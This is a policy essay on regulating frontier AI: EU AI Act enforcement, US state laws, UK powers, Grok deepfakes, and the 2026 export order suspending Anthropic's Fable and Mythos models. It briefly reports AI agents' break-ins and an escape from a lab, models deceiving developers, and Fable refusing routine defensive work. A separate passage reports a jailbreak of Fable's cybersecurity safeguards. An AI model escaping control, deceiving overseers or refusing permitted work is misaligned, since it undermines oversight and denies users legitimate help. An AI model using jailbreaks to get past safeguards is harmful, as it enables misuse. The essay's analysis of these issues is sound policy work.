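The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail about these duties, so the details are in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

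Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The first three are largely about misuse, and the last is about misalignment. For each risk, the developer defines levels based on what a model can do, states which levels it would accept, and justifies the choice to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The Code mostly suggests measures that developers already use, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, scanning requests and answers, and giving vetted users access first.

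The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights or property. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

These rules would probably require a developer to report a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge within ten days if its chatbot's answers had contributed to the deaths. They would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the account it banned eight months earlier, because no harm had yet occurred.

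Fraud is not among the four risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could conceivably include a model making scams much cheaper to run across Europe. But most frauds are small, so a developer could easily conclude that the risk was not systemic.

### From a question to a recall

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

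The Office usually begins by requesting information. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring the second request can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to demand all the access that the developer's own staff have, including the weights and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. This is far more access than METR has at Anthropic.

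The Commission can appoint outside experts to test AI models. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with the developer or one of its competitors in the previous twelve months. The rule is sensible but awkward, because the people best qualified to test these models often have agreements with the companies that make them.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require new safeguards or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it fines a company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding. A developer can choose what level of risk is acceptable, but the Commission can overrule it.

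### The first four months

Before August, European officials depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered them access to a new model in the spring. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, saying it had been invited at short notice. The Commission said it would get access if necessary once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

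Both companies were more forthcoming about their agents' break-ins. They told the Commission before they told the public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

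Most of those letters seem to have been about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about safety. The Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators have, and how they monitor use after release. The question about monitoring bears most directly on misuse, because the answers could include the figures on flagged accounts and police referrals that companies have not published.

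In September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and reports that new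 models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 6 December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an escape does not count. The Commission can respond that a company that sells models with systemic risk must keep its whole operation secure.

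The case will show whether the Commission accepts a company's description of its own safeguards, but not what the EU expects of a developer whose customers commit crimes, because neither break-in was misuse.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding duties depend too much on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results and, where necessary, to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

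The Commission has the legal power to do this but may not have enough staff. Its AI Office had about 140 staff before the powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has launched complaint and whistleblower tools, which could help it find false declarations without testing every model.

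### California and New York

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California |
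| **Main duties** | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents |
| **Reporting deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
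| **Enforcer** | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

Both state laws concern catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

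The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured about 33 people, would fall below SB 53's threshold. A million scams that each took $1,000 would cost their victims $1 billion, but the law would treat them as a million separate incidents. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without doing anything about fraud.

The duty to report incidents is narrow too. The law requires a developer to report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably be reportable only under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

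Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The law still requires developers to write a plan and follow it. A lenient plan is easier to follow than a strict one, although the company has to publish it and face the criticism.

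In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's published plan required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the plan required the safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. A regulator with power over the plan's content could have told the company to clear up the ambiguity, but California's attorney general can only argue about what the wording meant.

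Some of the penalties are also small for companies of this size. If a developer saves $5 million by skipping a safety assessment and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million to make skipping it unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum is easily large enough for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would reduce the expected gain by only $100,000. California's law, SB 53, can still deter developers through embarrassment, since it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Customers and investors would probably take a proven lie more seriously than the fine.

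California's attorney general has so far made more visible use of older law, as in the suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

### Federal override and federal testing

Developers have complained that 50 states could write 50 different laws. In December 2025, after the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI rules, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and states that have them could lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress or a court can override one. The Democrats who take over Congress in January will probably want federal duties for developers in return for an override.

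Senators have already proposed some of those duties. On 24 September 2026, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill provides for penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum, a single continuing violation would exceed California's highest penalty on the fifth day. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

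Democrats' plans for January also include independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes. This would remedy the main weakness of the state laws, which let a company describe its own tests. It would do less to reduce everyday misuse, such as fraud, unless the tests covered it. An examiner can measure whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, but a more useful test for fraud would measure how quickly the company notices an account that produces thousands of scam letters.

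### Britain's clause on AI companies

Britain has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with the developers' consent and cannot compel them to cooperate. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it the power to do so.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a clause in a British bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

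The complaint about scrutiny is fair, whether or not one supports the powers. The powers are broad, and ministers rather than an independent body would decide whether to use them. The clause is also part of a bill about the security of essential services, so it could help the government find out whether a model makes it easier to attack power stations, but it is poorly suited to addressing scams against individuals or fake intimate images.

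### Grok under older online safety laws

Britain and the EU already had laws on harmful online content when people began using Grok to undress others in photographs. These laws apply mainly to platforms, so X, the social network on which Grok operates, had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

In late 2025 and early 2026, anyone on X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask in a few words for a sexualised version. Users did this to women and children, and some of the images showed children being hurt. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

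Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts that Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X in early January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Within days, X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people in this way. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open, and that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, began its own.

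Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but it must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a full opportunity to respond. Early in 2026, Ofcom confirmed in a freedom of information response, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI, Grok's developer. In October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom (2026) published an update rather than a final decision.

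The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other, so it may not cover a chatbot that answers one person at a time. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned that its power over standalone chatbots is limited. Ofcom can act when an image appears on X, but it may have no power over the same image if a user makes it in a separate app and saves it to a phone. In February 2026, ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

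The European Commission opened its investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, under the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks of their services every year. X had filed three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December.

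The public pressure and the investigations seem to have had some effect, since X changed the tool in January without waiting for a ruling. But in June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still carried such images.

An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. This is persuasive for X, which apparently ignored its existing duty to assess the risk, but a new rule is necessary for apps that no large platform hosts. Delays would affect either kind of rule. Neither regulator had announced a final decision after ten months, even though these are among the clearest cases a regulator will get, since images of child sexual abuse are illegal whoever makes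 them.

### Whether the laws reach everyday fraud

Scams are much more common than catastrophes, but the laws written for AI developers deal mainly with catastrophes.

| Law | AI-written scams | Fake intimate images | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if they amount to a systemic risk | Ban on nudification tools | Covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
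| Online Safety Act and Digital Services Act | Posts and some adverts on platforms, not email | Covered when someone posts them on a platform | Only as illegal content on a platform |

Platform law is therefore the main statutory protection against AI-assisted fraud, and regulators have started to use it. On 3 December 2026 the EU preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that people in the EU saw millions of these advertisements billions of times. Some used AI-made images or recordings of public figures appearing to recommend an investment.

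The Commission says Meta identified the risk but let it continue largely unchanged through four annual assessments. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures. If the finding stands, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

These measures are practical because they don't depend on knowing which model produced the advertisement. Meta can check an advertiser's identity even if the fraudster used an open-weight model on a private computer. But the duty applies only to the platform. A developer whose chatbot wrote the script has no corresponding duty, and a fraudster who sends emails avoids the platform. The case is also slow. The Commission opened it in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the findings.

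### Cost and paperwork

Opponents of these laws argue that compliance takes money and staff away from making products better, including safer. Suppose a company needs ten specialists at $300,000 a year each to write assessments and answer officials. The $3 million cost would be 30 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.6 per cent for a company at California's threshold of $500 million. California's revenue threshold spares small companies. The EU's computing threshold does so less reliably, because a well-funded small company can train a large model. Most companies above either threshold were already writing safety plans voluntarily, so the law would add less than the full $3 million to their costs.

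Regulation may also delay useful products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. A delay can do harm if defenders need the newest model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. But Britain had no AI statute binding developers, so something else must explain its 7 per cent, perhaps privacy law or the companies' own priorities. If the same causes operate in the EU, its additional rules would account for about four percentage points. That is a modest drawback if the rules prevent even one serious attack.

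Different deadlines add to the work. A developer might have to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen, and follow a separate timetable in Europe. New York removed much of the duplication by copying California's definitions, and a company can write one report in time for the earliest deadline. A single federal law would be simpler still, provided it was at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

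X's reports to the Commission support a more damaging objection, that a company can file reports without reducing the risk. X filed every year but left out Grok, the tool that caused the scandal. An official who had read the first report and asked why Grok was missing could have raised the problem before the images appeared. The omission is now evidence against the company. A reporting law's value depends on someone in government having the time and expertise to ask such questions.

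## Approving models and vetting users before access is given

X could leave Grok out of its reports because it had never needed permission to offer the tool. An approval rule bars a company from selling a model, or a person from using it, until someone has examined the evidence and agreed.

A public authority can license a model or the company that makes it. A company can vet its customers by checking who they are and what they want before it opens an account. It can also sell a heavily guarded version of a model to the public and reserve a more powerful one for users it has approved.

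### Who asks whom for permission

Licensing is stricter than registration. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2023 essay by Guha, Lawrence and other Stanford researchers, explains that a company that registers can go ahead once it has told the government what it is doing, while one that needs a licence has to wait for officials to decide.

The United States has no general licence for AI models, but senators have proposed several. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would apply to an independent body for a licence before release. A bill by Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would license companies instead of models, and only companies with enough users and sales to count as dominant. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule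 could miss an important newcomer.

Banks routinely vet their customers, as the law requires, but AI companies do much less vetting. When the U.S. government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners off two of its models, the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to look for foreign staff who might use the models indirectly, such as through a sales platform or an automated agent. A developer that wants to vet everyone who uses its models therefore has to rely on deployers to check their own users.

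Restricted access involves both choosing a model and vetting its users. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British testing body AISI found the preview to be the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three out of ten attempts.

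Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber under a similar scheme, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. OpenAI now has a public model with standard restrictions, a middle tier with looser filters for defensive work, and the Cyber model as the top tier.

| | What the applicant submits | Who decides | Test | On refusal |
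|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence for a model** | Test results, safety plan, details of the model | Public authority | A legal standard | Release is illegal, usually with a right of appeal |
| **Licence for a developer** | Evidence of competence and compliance | Public authority | A legal standard | The company cannot operate, usually with a right of appeal |
| **Customer vetting** | Identity, employer, purpose | The company selling access | The company's criteria and any legal bans | No account |
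| **Restricted access** | The organisation's work and intended use | The developer, sometimes with officials | Mostly unpublished | Only the more guarded model |

A person refused by one company can try another. Vetting by a single developer therefore protects the public only to the extent that its model is more useful for causing harm than whatever else the person can get.

### What a restriction costs

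In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction that stops misuse also stops some legitimate use, and may well stop more legitimate use than misuse. They think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. A general ban on using AI to write persuasive emails would not be targeted, since it would stop far more salespeople than fraudsters.

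A tool that finds flaws in software is a harder case. A defender has to find a flaw in order to repair it, and an attacker has to find the same flaw in order to exploit it. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use such a tool and 100 of them are attackers. The developer's checks turn away 95 of the attackers, but also 30 per cent of the 9,900 defenders, which is 2,970 people. If the average attacker would do damage *H* and the average defender would prevent damage *B*, the checks do more good than harm only if

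95 × *H* > 2,970 × *B*

An attacker must therefore be able to do at least 31 times as much damage as a defender would prevent. That is plausible for a tool that can disable a hospital's network. But if half of the rejected attackers can do the same damage with another model, the figure doubles to about 63. If better checks cut the share of rejected defenders to 10 per cent, it falls to about 10. The numbers are invented, and a rejected defender may still have a weaker tool, but the example shows that a restriction's value depends heavily on what attackers can get elsewhere.

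A developer can instead keep the tool on general sale and filter what people ask of it. Anthropic deliberately set the filters on Fable, the public version of Mythos, to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports complaints from some security professionals that Fable refused routine defensive work. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards.

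Vetted organisations avoid much of this because Mythos has fewer filters. But a bank with a security department can probably prove that it is a genuine defender more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, and attackers would want to find flaws in either one's code.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with Anthropic's strongest safeguards yet, while Mythos went only to Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, the U.S. government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets round the safeguards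 for a wide range of harmful tasks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

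The export order came ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review of new models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the export order as the same mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed, with even less process.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for its own foreign staff and a list of approved organisations. The list contained more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

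The US withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

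Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so legitimate users continued to face some disruption after the government lifted the order. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

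Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

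The restrictions on GPT-5.6 had ended by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration had cleared the model, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. A developer reading both statements would struggle to tell whether it needed approval.

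### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports his account that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious weakness in the model, and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. In Sacks' account, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety and the order was a last resort.

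In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out a more general argument that officials who fear foreigners could obtain a dangerous capability should stop access at once and judge the technical merits later. A wrongful suspension lasts days or weeks, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. This is a good argument for a short pause, provided that someone judges the merits promptly.

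Anthropic replied that the reported technique did not expose any capability unique to Fable or Mythos. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It knew of no harm from the technique. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

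Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and it had an obvious interest in the result. CyberScoop does say that, by all accounts, the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. Officials may also have worried less about this technique than about what the next one would make possible.

### The order as regulation

The Commerce Department's legal basis was plausible in part. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Officials have often used such letters to stop chip sales to named buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to all foreigners.

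It is also doubtful that using a chatbot involves an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A file of the model's weights probably counts as technology, but users receive only answers, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

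The government could respond that access may eventually give away some of the technology because, as Anthropic itself has warned, foreign developers can train their own model on a large number of another model's answers. It could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein takes the second argument seriously but thinks it would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters did not work. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted that existing law already covered it.

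The order took effect without formal notice. If Sacks is right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, the company had some warning, but its customers had none. Congress requires officials to consult and give public notice before they identify an emerging technology for control. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it.

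Lutnick's reasons were thin. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain which military uses he had in mind or how the models would help with them. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. The department could have published the test it was applying without helping any attacker.

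Anthropic had little prospect of a useful **appeal**. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, leaving only very narrow grounds. Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) summarises a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington required a challenger to show, among other things, that officials had plainly exceeded their powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Anthropic could also have brought a constitutional claim, as it did against the Defense Department, but that suit took months. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly. Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted it a week later.

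The order was poorly matched to the risk. By Anthropic's account, the models that could reproduce the results in Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, so Chinese military intelligence could have lost access to Fable and still had every capability the report revealed. Nationality was also a poor test for misuse. An American criminal posed the same danger as a foreign one, and some of Anthropic's foreign employees may have been among the people best able to fix the problem.

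Suspending Mythos made even less sense as a response to the jailbreak. The weakness was in Fable's safeguards, and Mythos users were vetted organisations that already had the capabilities those safeguards were meant to block. Officials could reasonably have worried that a partner would leak access, but that would have been a reason to inspect Glasswing's vetting.

Critics also suspected a vendetta, because the Defense Department was still fighting Anthropic in court and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. Still, Anthropic was threatened with prosecution, while OpenAI only received a request. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, may be closest to the truth in suggesting that the order was a contested safety intervention that used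 the wrong legal tool because export control was the only one immediately available.

After the order, Anthropic built a better filter for the reported technique within weeks and agreed to report malicious activity, though it might have done both without the shutdown. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI could have run the same test before the order.

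### No agreed standard for a licence

One of Guha and colleagues' main objections to licensing AI is that nobody has agreed on what a model must do to pass, and the dispute over Fable bears this out. Examiners cannot test a general-purpose model against one known use, as they can a car in a crash test. A developer may also change the model every few weeks, so the authority has to decide which changes require a new licence.

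Registration requires less judgment, but officials still have to decide which models to register. Guha and colleagues doubt that a model's size or computing power will indicate danger for long, because smaller models keep improving and companies design products to stay below thresholds. Nvidia designed chips this way after the United States restricted exports of its faster ones. If officials instead test what a model can do, a developer could modify the model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

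Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A finding scores 0 if a publicly available tool produces an equivalent result under similar conditions. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score at or near 0. The scale seems sensible, but a company whose model was just suspended for nineteen days should not be the one to decide what would justify another suspension.

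Riegler and colleagues add that an attacker's ability depends on both the model and the software around it. They consider restrictions on individual models necessary but insufficient, and also want the whole system assessed by whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. A licensing authority that examined only the model would miss what a customer later built with it.

### Expertise and incumbents

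A licensing authority also needs people who can judge the evidence, and AI companies pay those people very well. Even a simple register takes work to enforce. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials in which almost 55 per cent of the sample had broken the rules on reporting results. Officials could have imposed penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delays, but had avoided doing so. But the essay also cites evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023, and an authority that had to examine even a small share of them would quickly fall behind.

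Supporters of licensing reply that almost none of those models would need a licence. OpenAI researchers have proposed licences only for models that pose severe risks to public safety. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that this was two days before the order. CAISI's work on Fable suggests that specialists can examine one model's safeguards within weeks, although CAISI was testing a specific complaint and had the developer's full attention.

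Guha and colleagues' third objection is that licensing favours established companies, which can cope with the paperwork and the wait. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $985 million. That figure covers all research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of the licence itself. But Altman and Microsoft have both advocated licensing, and they may expect it to hurt their smaller competitors more than them.

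A licence need not add much to the costs of a company that can train one of the most capable models. If a training run costs $500 million and the application costs $5 million, the licence adds 1 per cent. A law could also exempt companies with low revenue, as SB 53 largely does, though an exemption would let a small company release a dangerous model. Delay is harder to fix, because a start-up may run out of money during a six-month review, while a large company can rely on income from its existing products.

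The essay also questions whether licensing would reduce the gravest risks. It argues that the material chatbots offered on biological weapons was already available online, and that governments would do better to control laboratories and ingredients. The first claim is less convincing now, given the safeguards against biological misuse that several developers added in 2025. Controls on ingredients remain a good idea whether or not anyone licenses models.

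### How far AI resembles a medicine

Supporters often compare an AI licence with drug approval. To sell a new vaccine in the United States, a company submits its studies and a draft label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews them and may inspect the factory. The company has to show that the vaccine is safe enough to sell, so officials do not have to wait for an injury before they act. OpenAI's researchers proposed the same burden of proof for the riskiest models. They also suggested that companies may need a licence before developing such a model, because someone could steal it before its release.

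The FDA has approved medical devices that use AI since 1995, and by October 2022 it had approved more than 500. It has begun to let makers describe certain future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them all. This experience is useful for anyone designing a licence for AI, but each of those devices has a known medical purpose, while a chatbot's developer cannot list all of the chatbot's purposes in an application.

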